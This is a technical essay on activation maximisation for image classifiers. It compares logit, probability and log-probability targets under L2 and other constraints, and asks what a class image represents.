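The usual advice in activation maximisation is to maximise the logit, because maximising the softmax probability gives less clear images. Simonyan and colleagues gave this advice in a short paragraph in 2013, and *Feature Visualization* repeats it based on its authors' own experience. Researchers disagree about the cause. Simonyan and colleagues attribute it to the fact that the probability can be raised by lowering the other classes' logits, while later researchers suspect that the probability is hard to optimise. The L2 penalty may also play a part.

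### The argument of 2013

The argument of Simonyan and colleagues has three premises:

1. A class's probability can rise because the logits of its rivals fall.
2. A search that maximises the probability gets much of its gain in this way.
3. An image that lowers the rivals' logits shows the class less clearly.

The softmax formula implies that the probability can rise in this way, and Zhu and Cangelosi rederive this result. In the earlier example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the cat's probability is 0.21. If the chicken's logit falls to 0.2, the cat's probability rises to 0.51, although its own logit hasn't changed. If the cat's logit also falls, to 0.8, its probability still rises to 0.46.

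Whether a search goes this way depends on the network. As the previous section showed, the probability's gradient is proportional to ∇S_c − r, where r is the weighted average of the rivals' gradients. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other. If all the classes are equally probable at the mean image, r is an average of 999 gradients and is only about 3% as long as ∇S_c, so the first update goes almost entirely into raising the target's logit. If a single rival later holds nearly all the remaining probability, r is about as long as ∇S_c, and an update lowers that rival's logit about as much as it raises the target's. The gradients in a real network overlap, so an experimenter would have to measure how much each update raises the target's logit and how much it lowers the rivals'.

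The log-odds of the class make this measurement easy:

log(p_c/(1 − p_c)) = S_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(S_k).

Any gain in log-odds is the rise in the target's logit plus the fall in the rivals' term. Raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.9999 requires a gain of about 16.1. If the target's logit rose by 15, the fall in the rivals' term would account for little of that gain, but if the logit rose by only 3, it would account for most of it. Simonyan and colleagues do not report this split.

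The claim about clarity also needs evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in their 2019 survey. They argue that an image that activates only one class is easier to interpret because it contains only features that belong to that class. The hartebeest example in the previous section suggests that both views are partly right, because lowering the impala's logit brought out the hartebeest's distinctive mark but removed some of the antelope's body.

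The only evidence in the 2013 paper is a remark that the authors also tried maximising the probability and that the results "were not visually prominent", which they took as confirming their intuition. They don't show these images, name the classes, or say whether they adjusted λ or the step size for the new target. Their argument predicts this result, but so does any other explanation for poor softmax images. The wording is also ambiguous, because "not visually prominent" could mean confusing or merely faint.

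### The 2014 replication

A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published images made by maximising the softmax probability in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used a ready-made version of AlexNet with a top-1 error of 42.6%. For each of 20 example classes, they started near the mean image and used gradient ascent to raise the class probability to 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognisable. The network assigned them higher probabilities than it assigned most photographs. Its median confidence was 60.3% on the ImageNet validation set, and 86.7% on the photographs it classified correctly.

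They then added L2 decay, multiplying the centred image by 0.99 at every step. The average confidence fell to 98.591%, and more of the pictures had recognisable features.

According to the paper, the search quickly passed a probability of 99.99%, but the pictures were still poor. This rules out one version of the claim that the softmax is hard to optimise, namely that the search gets stuck at a low probability. The decay also made the pictures clearer while lowering the confidence, so a higher probability does not mean a clearer picture.

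The experiment provides less evidence about whether the logit is a better target, because it includes no logit images made with the same settings. Maximising the logit without a penalty would also be expected to produce unrecognisable pictures. The noisy "bell pepper" image in the 2019 survey came from a search with no constraint on the pixels, whatever the target.

Another experiment in the same paper raised the probability with an evolutionary algorithm, which altered images at random and kept the best one found so far for each class. When it drew the images with a small network that favours regular patterns, the median confidence reached 88.11%, but a group of dog and cat classes did much worse. Small gradients can't be the reason, because the algorithm did not use gradients. One of the paper's two explanations is that ImageNet has many breeds of dog, so it is hard to find an image that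 scores highly for a Japanese spaniel and low for every similar breed. The other is that the classifier had seen more photographs of dogs and cats and was therefore less overfitted to them, which would make it harder to fool.

The evolved images also often contained features of the target class. The baseball had red stitching on a white background, and the remote control had a grid of buttons. According to the paper, evolution needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from others, not all its typical features. Raising a probability can therefore bring out real features of the class, though it is unclear how much of each gain came from lower scores for other classes.

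### Poor conditioning

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues propose that the earlier softmax images were poor because of "ill-conditioned optimization" rather than because the target includes the other classes' logits. Roughly, a search is ill-conditioned when no single step size suits the whole search. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) in the gradient of p_c grows about 250-fold as the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, so a step size that makes progress at the start may be far too large by the time the probability reaches 0.5.

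Suppose the target's logit is linear in the image, the rivals' logits stay fixed, and the steps are small. A search on the probability then takes a number of updates proportional to the integral of 1/(p_c(1 − p_c)) over the logit. If a search on the logit takes 100 updates to raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.5, a search on the log-probability with the same step size takes about 114, and a search on the probability takes about 14,700. About 90% of the updates in the search on the probability go to raising it from 0.001 to 0.01.

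Nguyen and colleagues recommend the log-probability because their probabilistic interpretation calls for it and because it worked well in their experiments. They also describe it as well behaved under optimisation, perhaps because p_c does not multiply the logit's gradient. They offer this explanation cautiously, as does the 2019 survey. However, their best pictures came from searching the inputs of a generator network trained to produce realistic images, and they do not show logit and log-probability images side by side. They also tried searching the pixels directly, using a network trained to remove noise from images as the prior. That version modelled photographs poorly and was slow to move from one kind of image to another. They had expected both problems, which concern the prior and the size of the search space, so the trial does not isolate the effect of using the log-probability as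 the target.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) maximises log p_c − λ‖x‖², the log-probability with an L2 penalty on the image itself, without a generator. It describes the results as mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, which produce a strong response but often look unnatural. The description relies on earlier work and does not compare the log-probability with the logit, so it cannot show whether the logit would have done better.

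#### The LogSumExp report

*Feature Visualization* offers more direct evidence against the conditioning explanation. It considers the possibility that the softmax is just harder to optimise, and tries a remedy from work on adversarial examples. The remedy subtracts the LogSumExp of the logits, log Σ_k exp(S_k), from S_c, which gives the log-probability without first computing a very small probability. The paper reports that this did not seem to work any better than using the raw probabilities.

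The LogSumExp form should have helped if small gradients were the whole problem. The choice of optimiser may explain why it didn't. The article used Adam to make its images unless it states otherwise. The gradients of p_c and log p_c differ only by the factor p_c, and Adam's rescaling largely cancels this difference as long as p_c changes slowly. Small gradients would therefore have done little harm when maximising p_c directly, so the LogSumExp form would have made little difference.

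On that reading, the report supports the 2013 argument. Adam would have removed most of the scaling problem from both softmax targets, yet the logits still gave better pictures. The L2 penalty cannot explain this either, because the article's standard settings do not include one. But the article does not say which optimiser these trials used, and it describes them in only a sentence or two, without pictures or measurements, so it is hardly stronger evidence than the 2013 remark.

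The article adds that strong regularisation with a generative model solves the problem, whatever its cause. This is compatible with both explanations. A generator that produces only realistic images leaves the search few ways to lower the other classes' logits with meaningless patterns. It also changes the path of the search, which could make the optimisation easier. We therefore can't infer from the good results in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* how the log-probability would perform with only an L2 penalty.

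### The same λ can hold the probability's image at the mean

The L2 penalty suggests a third explanation, which is a derivation rather than a published result about class images. The previous section showed that the image that maximises the penalised probability must have a small penalty, because the probability can never gain more than 1. A search that starts at the mean image can do much worse than that best image, because the gradient is so weak at the start.

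Suppose an image has one pixel, x, and S_c = x. The other classes' logits are constant, so the search cannot raise the class's probability by lowering them. The class has a probability of 0.001 at the mean image, and λ is 0.01. The search stops where the gradient of the target equals the gradient of the penalty, 0.02x.

| Target | Gradient at the mean image | Pixel value where the search stops | Probability there |
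|---|---|---|---|
| S_c | 1 | 50 | almost 1 |
| log p_c | 0.999 | 8.5 | 0.83 |
| p_c | 0.000999 | 0.05 | 0.00105 |

Maximising the probability gives an image with a thousandth of the contrast of the one from maximising the logit, and its class probability is hardly higher than the mean image's. A much better image exists at x = 8.2, where the probability is 0.79 and the penalised objective is 0.11 instead of 0.001. The search can't reach it from the mean image, because the penalty's gradient is larger than the probability's until x is about 4.8.

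The same thing happens over a wide range of λ. Let G be the length of the logit's gradient, p₀ the probability at the mean image and u the rise in the logit since the start. While the probability is small, it is about p₀ exp(u), and the search stops where

u exp(−u) = p₀G²/(2λ).

The left side reaches its maximum, 1/e, at u = 1. If λ is larger than e·p₀G²/2, the search on the probability therefore stops before the logit has risen by 1. With p₀ = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.00136G². At that λ, a search on the logit would raise it by about 368. So any λ large enough to keep the logit search from raising the logit by more than 368 also stops the probability search near the mean image. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so these numbers are only a guide, but the gap between 1 and 368 is very large.

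If Simonyan and colleagues kept the same λ when they switched from the logit to the softmax probability, their softmax images could have been almost blank, and "not visually prominent" would be a literal description. They do not report whether they changed λ.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's images are consistent with the derivation, even though their L2 decay did not trap the search near the mean image. Their average confidence of 98.591% shows that the searches generally escaped that region. They applied the decay directly, so a large step size would have made the implied λ small.

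#### Evidence from adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner found a similar imbalance in adversarial examples. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they compared seven target functions, each combined with a penalty on the L2 size of the change to a photograph or digit. They tuned the target's weight separately for each function. The results below are averages over 1,000 trials on handwritten digits in their "average case", using one of their three methods for keeping pixels in range.

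| Function based on | Successful trials | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the target's logit and the strongest rival's | 100% | 3.47 |
| Cross-entropy (minus the log-probability) | 100% | 4.35 |
| Probability, up to 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 (successes only) |

One function of the probability failed in almost half the trials, even with a weight chosen separately for it. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its changes to the image were about 25% larger than those made using the logit gap. Another logarithmic function of the probability produced changes within about 3% of the size of those made using the logit gap, so the exact form of the function also mattered.

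Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to changes in the size of the gradient. A fixed weight works only if the target and the penalty stay roughly in balance throughout the search. They report a gradient of about a millionth around the original image and about a half at the finished adversarial example. The probability function needed an average weight of about a million to start the search, which was far too large once the image had begun to change. They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it fits less well there because the gradient of the log-probability is not small when the probability is low.

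These results support the idea that no single λ suits a search on the probability from start to finish, but they don't show that the same imbalance spoiled the class images of 2013. An adversarial search usually starts from an image that the network confidently assigns to another class, so the target's probability may be much lower than at the mean image. A search also counted as a success if the network gave the new label, whether or not the image looked like the new class, so an image that worked entirely by lowering the rivals' logits would have counted. The best function in the comparison includes the strongest rival's logit, so including a rival doesn't make the optimisation difficult, though it could still make a class image less clear.

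### What recent work maximises

Recent papers use both targets. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier by adjusting a text prompt until a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, produces images that strongly activate a chosen unit. For a class it maximises the log-probability, log p_c, and for a hidden unit it maximises the plain activation.

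Taking the logarithm does not prevent every small gradient. When Carnemolla and colleagues used this target alone in preliminary experiments, the gradient that reached the prompt was too small, and the search slowed down or failed to converge. The gradient had to pass back from the classifier through the diffusion model and a language model. They solved the problem by adding a second task with a shorter path to the prompt.

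*DAM* (Tan, 2024) also uses the log-probability as its target. It generates three-dimensional point clouds, with a diffusion model as a learned prior. Tan compared targets and reports better results on most measures with the log-probability, but because of these differences in method, the finding may not carry over to pixels under an L2 penalty.

Recent work on pathology classifiers uses logits, as do Zhu and Cangelosi. Ukaye and colleagues also use logits, and they keep the L2 penalty. The log-probability is thus more common in work with a generative model, though there are exceptions, such as the generator-based images of hartebeests and impalas in the previous section, which came from logits.

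This division does not settle which target gives clearer pictures. Bayes' rule already gives researchers who use a generative model a reason to choose the log-probability. Researchers who search the pixels directly have mostly followed earlier practice.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could test all three explanations with one network by changing the target, the penalty and the step size separately. Every search for a class should start from the same image, such as the mean image plus one fixed draw of faint noise. The four targets would be the logit, the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds. The log-odds are useful because their gradient, ∇S_c − r, includes the rivals but has no factor that vanishes at low or high probability.

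The experimenter would run all four targets under three conditions:

- **One λ for all targets**, with the same step size. This repeats what Simonyan and colleagues may have done.
- **A separate λ for each target**, chosen so that the finished images have the same norm.
- **Normalised steps and a fixed norm.** Each update moves the image by the same distance along the gradient, whatever the gradient's length. Rescaling the image to a set norm then replaces the penalty.

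With normalised steps, maximising the probability, the log-probability or the log-odds must produce the same image, apart from rounding, because their gradients always point in the same direction. The experimenter can use this to check the code, and then only has to compare ∇S_c with ∇S_c − r, which differ only in whether they include the rivals.

The three explanations predict different results:

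| Explanation | One λ | Separate λ | Normalised steps, fixed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the rivals | Logit clearest | Logit clearest | Logit clearest |
| Poor conditioning | Probability poor, log-odds as clear as the logit | Probability still poor | All equally clear |
| Penalty too strong for the probability | Probability almost blank | All equally clear | All equally clear |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, images made by maximising the probability might be almost blank with a shared λ, and still be less clear than those made by maximising the logit once the norms are matched. The classes tested should therefore include some with close rivals, such as the two elephants, and some without, such as the lemon. If lowering rival classes' logits is the cause, the two methods' images should differ most for classes whose rivals share many of their features.

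People who don't know the target class should judge the pictures by choosing the class from a list. At each update, the program should record how much of the gain in log-odds came from the target's logit and how much from the other classes' logits. That record would directly test the second premise of the 2013 argument, even if the pictures looked the same. The calculations should use 64-bit numbers, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, which makes the computed gradient zero.

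## Other constraints on the image, compared with L2

Class images can depend heavily on the constraint, as a linear example shows. Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes of two-pixel images, with centred means (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the two pixels are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 0.1. As in the earlier example with two waves, the ideal linear classifier (the linear discriminant) weights each pixel by its mean divided by its variance. The logit of the first class is therefore S = x₁ + 10x₂ plus a constant, and with λ = 0.5 its L2 image is (1, 10).

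No member of the class looks like this image, because the second pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.32 and its value of 10 is more than 28 standard deviations above the class mean. The pixel has a large weight because it is reliable, not because it is bright.

Dividing each squared value by the pixel's variance gives the penalty λ(x₁² + x₂²/0.1), and the best image becomes (1, 1), the class mean. With λ = 0.5, the penalised objective equals the log-density of images in the class plus a constant, so it peaks at the mean. If the pixels are correlated, the penalty becomes λxᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is their covariance matrix, and the best image for weights w is Σw/(2λ).

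The L2 image shows how strongly the logit responds to each pixel. The weighted image shows a typical member of the class, but someone who saw only (1, 1) couldn't tell that the logit is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel.

For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Σ has about 11 billion distinct entries, and a Gaussian describes photographs poorly. Researchers have therefore tried simpler ways to favour natural-looking images. *Feature Visualization* places these on a scale from no constraint, which produces adversarial patterns, to searching a dataset of real photographs. High-frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors fall in between. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic, but also more likely to show things that merely accompany what the classifier responds to.

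### Total variation and blurring

The L2 penalty does not depend on how pixel values are arranged, so it permits high-frequency noise. A total variation penalty depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels. At each position, *SALVE* squares the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds them and takes the square root. The earlier rows (10, 10, −10, −10) and (10, −10, 10, −10) have the same L2 penalty, but their total variations are 20 and 60. According to *Feature Visualization*, Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced the total variation penalty in work on reconstructing photographs from a network's internal activations.

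A total variation penalty does not limit pixel values. A uniform picture has a total variation of zero however bright it is. Doubling the contrast of any other picture doubles its total variation, but also doubles a linear logit, apart from its constant term. So with a linear logit and total variation as the only penalty, either no image scores higher than the mean image or the score can increase without limit. Adding an L2 term guarantees that a best image exists, which is a good reason to use both, as *SALVE* does.

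Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image instead. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel removes more than 99% of a wave that alternates at every pixel, but only about 2% of a wave 32 pixels long. L2 decay shrinks both waves by the same factor. Blurring takes longer to compute than the other constraints, so they blurred the image only every fourth step.

*Feature Visualization* notes that penalising total variation and blurring the image both discourage real edges along with noise. Blurring discourages sharp edges more, because it always softens a sudden drop from 10 to −10, whereas the total variation of that drop is 20 whether it happens between two pixels or gradually over several. A bilateral filter, which preserves edges while it smooths, improves the results slightly.

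#### The search over 300 settings

Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring and L2 decay with two kinds of clipping, both of which reset pixels to the mean image. One resets the pixels with the smallest values, and the other resets those with the smallest estimated contribution to the activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying each colour value by its gradient, summing over the three colours and taking the absolute value. The two rules would choose the same pixels in a finished class image made under the L2 penalty alone, because the gradient there is 2λx, which makes a pixel's contribution 2λ times the sum of its squared colour values.

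Each constraint helped somewhat on its own, but combinations worked better. The four combinations from their random search, mentioned earlier, had these settings:

| L2 decay per step | Blur width in pixels | Smallest values reset | Smallest contributions reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | no blur | 20% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 90% |

The first combination produces a few important regions of a gorilla against an empty background, and the third, which Yosinski and colleagues liked best, produces smoother patterns. Three of the four combinations use blurring, and only one uses substantial L2 decay. But Yosinski and colleagues chose the combinations by eye and wanted variety, so the table does not rank the constraints.

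Decay, blurring and clipping contain no information about any class, yet some of the beetle pictures have structure that extends over more than 100 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues therefore conclude that the classifier's weights contain the layout of a beetle. This argument works only when the constraints are simple.

### Random shifts and rotations

The program can discourage noise without a penalty by shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each update. The search then maximises the average logit over many versions of the image, and noise does little to raise that average.

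With a linear logit, random shifts average the weights of neighbouring pixels. Suppose the weights along a row alternate between 1 and −1, and the program shifts the image by either zero or one pixel, with equal probability. The average weight at every pixel is then zero, so an alternating pattern no longer raises the expected logit. A long run of equal weights would barely change. Shifts are therefore well suited to suppressing the checkerboards that strided convolutions and pooling leave in the gradient, because those patterns repeat every few pixels. An L2 penalty doesn't favour patterns that survive a shift over those that don't.

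*Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective. Its standard procedure pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues write that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that for modern architectures no number of transformations is enough.

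### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The same objective can also produce a different picture if the program adjusts numbers other than pixel values. *Feature Visualization* stores the image as Fourier coefficients, scaled so that waves of every frequency have about the same energy in typical photographs. It also removes the correlations between red, green and blue.

Each wave has the form X_f = s_f z_f, where s_f is its usual size and z_f is the number that the program adjusts. If the logit's gradient with respect to X_f is G_f, a step of plain gradient ascent with learning rate η changes X_f by ηs_f²G_f. When s_f is proportional to 1/f, a wave with ten times the frequency changes by a hundredth as much for the same gradient. The article used Adam, which makes the steps in z_f roughly the same size, so the wave changes by roughly a tenth as much.

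This technique, called preconditioning, changes the path of the search but not which image has the highest objective. It can therefore change which local optimum the search reaches, and it affects the result of any search that stops early. In the linear example, rescaling the second pixel by its standard deviation multiplies its steps by 0.1. Without a penalty, the search then moves from the mean image along (1, 1) rather than (1, 10), so an unfinished search gives much the same image as the covariance-weighted penalty.

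The article leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also constrains the image. Its searches kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they had not converged. With all other constraints switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The linear example suggests that stopping early could explain this.

Applying the L2 penalty to the rescaled numbers z_f instead of the pixels makes the preference for low frequencies permanent. The penalty becomes λΣ|X_f|²/s_f², which is the one described earlier that matches the spectrum of photographs. In the linear example, this changes the L2 image from (1, 10) to (1, 1).

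#### Direct Ascent Synthesis

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) adjusts the image at many resolutions at once. It takes components ranging from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarges them all to full size, adds them up and applies a function that keeps the pixel values in range. Every component can contribute to a broad patch of colour, but only the finest can contribute to pixel-to-pixel noise, so the method favours low frequencies for much the same reason as Fourier scaling.

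The power spectrum of Fort and Whitaker's example picture falls roughly as 1/f², as it does in photographs. In their experiments, optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Random shifts, added noise and several networks brought some structure but not a coherent scene. Adding the components at many resolutions then gave a natural-looking picture. The shifts of up to 56 pixels and the noise were still essential, because the components alone were not enough.

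The search used three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure the similarity between the picture and a written description, and maximised that similarity instead of a class logit. Extra prompts discouraged lettering or specified a particular style. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work for a single ImageNet logit. Some versions of CLIP were particularly bad at generating images, and Fort and Whitaker could not identify why.

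### Fixing the strength of every frequency

Fel and colleagues introduced MACO, which fixes the magnitude, or strength, of each wave in the image at its average over a large set of photographs. It optimises only the phases, which determine where each wave's light and dark bands fall. They chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

They were motivated by measuring class images from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They maximised each ImageNet logit ten times with the Fourier method and averaged the spectra of the resulting images. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, a difference they had not seen with older networks such as VGG.

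Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the whole image, whereas MACO in effect fixes the norm at each frequency. By Parseval's theorem, every image in MACO's search space has the same sum of squares. An L2 penalty would lower the objective by the same amount for all of them and would not change which image is best, so there is no λ to choose.

If the logit is linear, the best MACO image gives each frequency the phase it has in the classifier's weights and the magnitude it has in photographs. The magnitude of the weights at each frequency therefore doesn't affect the image. A frequency that doesn't affect the logit still appears at full magnitude, with its initial phase. To reduce this clutter, MACO averages the input gradients over the whole search and makes regions with small gradients transparent.

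Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and direct pixel optimisation on 500 ImageNet classes and three networks. One of their measures was FID, which is lower when the features of generated pictures are closer to those of real photographs. For a ResNetV2, the scores were 313 for MACO, 318 for the Fourier method and 346 for pixels. For a vision transformer, they were 242, 258 and 269. The differences were clearer when six other classifiers labelled the pictures. Depending on the classifier, they recognised 82% to 97% of the ResNetV2's MACO pictures but 20% to 64% of its Fourier pictures.

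The fixed magnitudes explain only part of this advantage. MACO also adds noise and takes random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. In tests on another network, FlexiViT, removing the transparency, the crops and the noise raised MACO's FID from 211 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 scored by the Fourier method without its transformations. The removal also raised the final logit of the MACO pictures from 5.1 to 11.7. A constraint that makes a picture more natural can thus lower the logit being maximised.

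Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture need not explain the network well. If a classifier relies on a spurious feature, an informative picture might need a spectrum unlike a photograph's, and MACO rules out such spectra.

### Learned priors

A generator is a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. The experimenter feeds the generator's output into the classifier, holds the weights of both networks fixed and searches for the code that maximises the logit. The images of hartebeests and impalas described earlier came from such a search.

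For a linear generator, penalising the code's squared L2 norm is equivalent to the covariance-weighted penalty. Suppose the generator turns a code z into the picture Az, where the entries of z are independent normal variables with variance 1. Maximising the logit minus λ‖z‖² gives the picture AAᵀw/(2λ), and AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of the generator's pictures. A real generator is non-linear, so it can also reproduce details that no covariance matrix describes.

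The drawback of a learned prior is that we can no longer tell which parts of the image came from the classifier. Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the classifier uses only the second, so w = (0, 1). With λ = 0.5, the ordinary L2 image is (0, 1), which correctly leaves out the first pixel. The learned prior gives (0.9, 1). If the second pixel represented a goose and the first represented water, the picture would show a goose on water even though water had no effect on the logit. *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues both give this uncertainty as the main drawback of generator priors.

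#### Statistics stored in the classifier

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes its prior from the classifier. During training, batch normalisation layers store the mean and variance of the values in each channel. DeepInversion maximises the log-probability of the class and penalises differences between these stored statistics and those of the generated images, so it needs no photographs. The method does not work on vision transformers because they normally have no batch normalisation.

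The stored statistics describe photographs of all classes together, so a varied batch of pictures can match them more easily than a single picture. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports an FID for a ResNet50 of 36 with batches of 64 pictures and 124 with one picture at a time. Batching also makes each class image depend partly on the other pictures in its batch.

#### Matching photographs of the class

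VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, records the classifier's internal activations for real photographs of the class, such as 50 random goose photographs, and adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. For each channel, it sorts the activations by size and compares those of equal rank. If the new image has activations (3, 0, 5) and the sorted averages from the photographs are (1, 2, 6), the targets for the three positions are (2, 1, 6), and the mean squared difference is 1.

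This discourages repetition, because a picture with ten goose heads would have too many high activations. But sorting discards the activations' positions, much as the L2 penalty ignores the positions of pixels. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL has difficulty with objects whose parts have a complex spatial arrangement, such as ambulances.

They also ran the competing methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows how often that network, and separately CLIP, gave the finished pictures the intended label:

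| Pictures | Correct according to ResNet50 | FID | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| DeepInversion, one at a time | 100% | 124 | 4.7% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

MACO did much worse here than in its own paper, where other networks recognised most of its ResNetV2 pictures. The two tests used different networks and picture sizes, so small changes in the set-up may matter a great deal. The FID column compares features from the ResNet50, the same network whose features VITAL explicitly matched. CLIP's labels are a more independent test, and VITAL did much better than the other methods on them. For ViT-L-32, a vision transformer, CLIP recognised 56.0% of VITAL's pictures, 38.5% of those from Plug-In Inversion (a method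 that relies on random transformations) and 17.5% of MACO's.

These scores measure how closely a picture resembles the class, and VITAL takes much of that resemblance from photographs of the class. To make a class image, the basic form of VITAL minimises a function that contains neither the logit nor the probability, so the weights that connect the last internal layer to the goose output have no influence on the goose picture.

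The choice of reference photographs matters. *VITAL* reports that in one of its experiments, adding 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, with the classifier unchanged, cut CLIP's accuracy on the pictures from 66.6% to 47.3%. The ResNet50 still labelled 99.9% of the pictures correctly.

Görgün and colleagues partly address this by multiplying each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the basic method shows the whole mushroom, while the version with relevance estimates shows mostly the cap and little of the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people understand and one that reflects how the classifier decides.

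### Changing the classifier instead of the constraint

A plain search can also give a recognisable picture if the classifier has more suitable weights. In the linear example, training with weight decay in effect adds the same amount to both pixels' variances. If that amount is 1, the weights become proportional to 1/2 and 1/1.1, so the L2 image is proportional to (1, 1.8) instead of (1, 10). As the decay gets stronger, its proportions approach (1, 1).

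This improvement comes with lower accuracy. The original weights, which give the least typical class image in the example, misclassify about 0.05% of images. Weights proportional to (1, 1.8) misclassify about 0.7%, and equal weights misclassify about 2.8%.

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) found something similar with handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network with strong weight decay, then started from random noise and raised the probability of each digit for 100 steps. The results looked like plausible pen strokes, although the search used no image prior. The network gave these pictures probabilities of only 35% to 52%.

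Adversarial training is the better-known way to change the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognisable features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without any penalty on the image. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar and colleagues used such a network to generate pictures of whole classes. The classifier's resistance to small changes replaces an image prior, because the search can no longer raise the score by adding faint noise.

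Galloway and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested published, adversarially trained networks on digits and on CIFAR-10. Most of the pictures were unrecognisable, though the networks assigned them probabilities of 100%. A few digits were almost identifiable, and the "ship" pictures had more blue near the corners.

The two sets of results are hard to compare because Galloway and colleagues maximised the probability, which may be harder to optimise than a hidden unit's activation, and their searches were short. They got better pictures from a small CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially with weight decay, but its test accuracy was only 56%, about 32 percentage points below the published network's. Adversarial training probably helps in many cases, but it doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture.

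Retraining also changes the classifier being studied, while constraints on the image leave it as it is. If a hospital wants to know what its existing classifier responds to, a clear picture from a retrained version may show features that the original does not use.

### L2 as one term among several

In methods meant to produce recognisable pictures, the L2 penalty is now usually secondary to other constraints. *SALVE* combines it with total variation and random transformations. It visualises features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the classifier's internal activations as a combination of a few features. For a feature linked to golf balls, the image changed from random noise to round shapes and then to a golf ball's characteristic texture. Because all three constraints were active at once, the image doesn't show how much the L2 penalty contributed.

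DeepInversion and VITAL also add small L2 and total variation terms. Görgün and colleagues write that VITAL works reasonably well without these terms, which remove some remaining noise and small artefacts. In such methods, the picture looks natural mostly because of the other constraints, and the L2 term mainly discourages large pixel values.

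## Whether the image represents the class

A class image can represent its class in at least four senses. It can score higher on the objective than any other image, look like a typical member of the class, show what distinguishes the class from others, or show what the network relies on when it classifies real photographs. Simonyan and colleagues call their image representative in terms of the network's scoring model, which means only that it scores high on the objective. People who look at these images usually want to learn one of the other three things.

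A small example gives a different answer for each sense. Suppose a network has two classes, goose and swan, and responds to three features of an image: a long neck (x₁), a marking that geese have and swans lack (x₂), and a fine pattern that never occurs in photographs (x₃). The logits are

S_goose = x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃

S_swan = x₁ − 2x₂.

A typical goose photograph has the values (1, 1, 0), and λ is 0.5.

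| Sense of "representative" | How to measure it here | Neck | Marking | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest objective | Best image under the L2 penalty | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Typical member | Typical goose photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distinctive | Weights of S_goose − S_swan | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| In use on photographs | Weight times value in the typical photograph | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The fine pattern dominates the class image, although it never affects a photograph's label. Removing the term 5x₃ from the network would leave every photograph's label unchanged but would change the class image from (1, 2, 5) to (1, 2, 0).

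### What the highest objective guarantees

The method seeks only to maximise the objective, and gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum. Even the image that maximises the objective does so partly by having little contrast. The pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph typically lie about 57 brightness levels from the mean, so with λ = 0.001 the penalty on an ordinary photograph is about 490,000. Logits rarely exceed a few dozen, so the mean image, which has no penalty, has a higher objective than practically every photograph of a goose. However, no image with an equal or smaller norm has a higher logit than the image that maximises the objective. To compare a class image with photographs, an experimenter should therefore first rescale each centred photograph to the norm of the class image.

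A high objective doesn't make an image typical, even if the L2 penalty is read as a Gaussian prior. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence contains about 400 tails. Similarly, the most probable image under the Gaussian prior is the mean image, but a typical draw from it looks like static. AlexNet gave a probability of 99.99% to unrecognisable pictures, so a high score alone doesn't make an image typical either.

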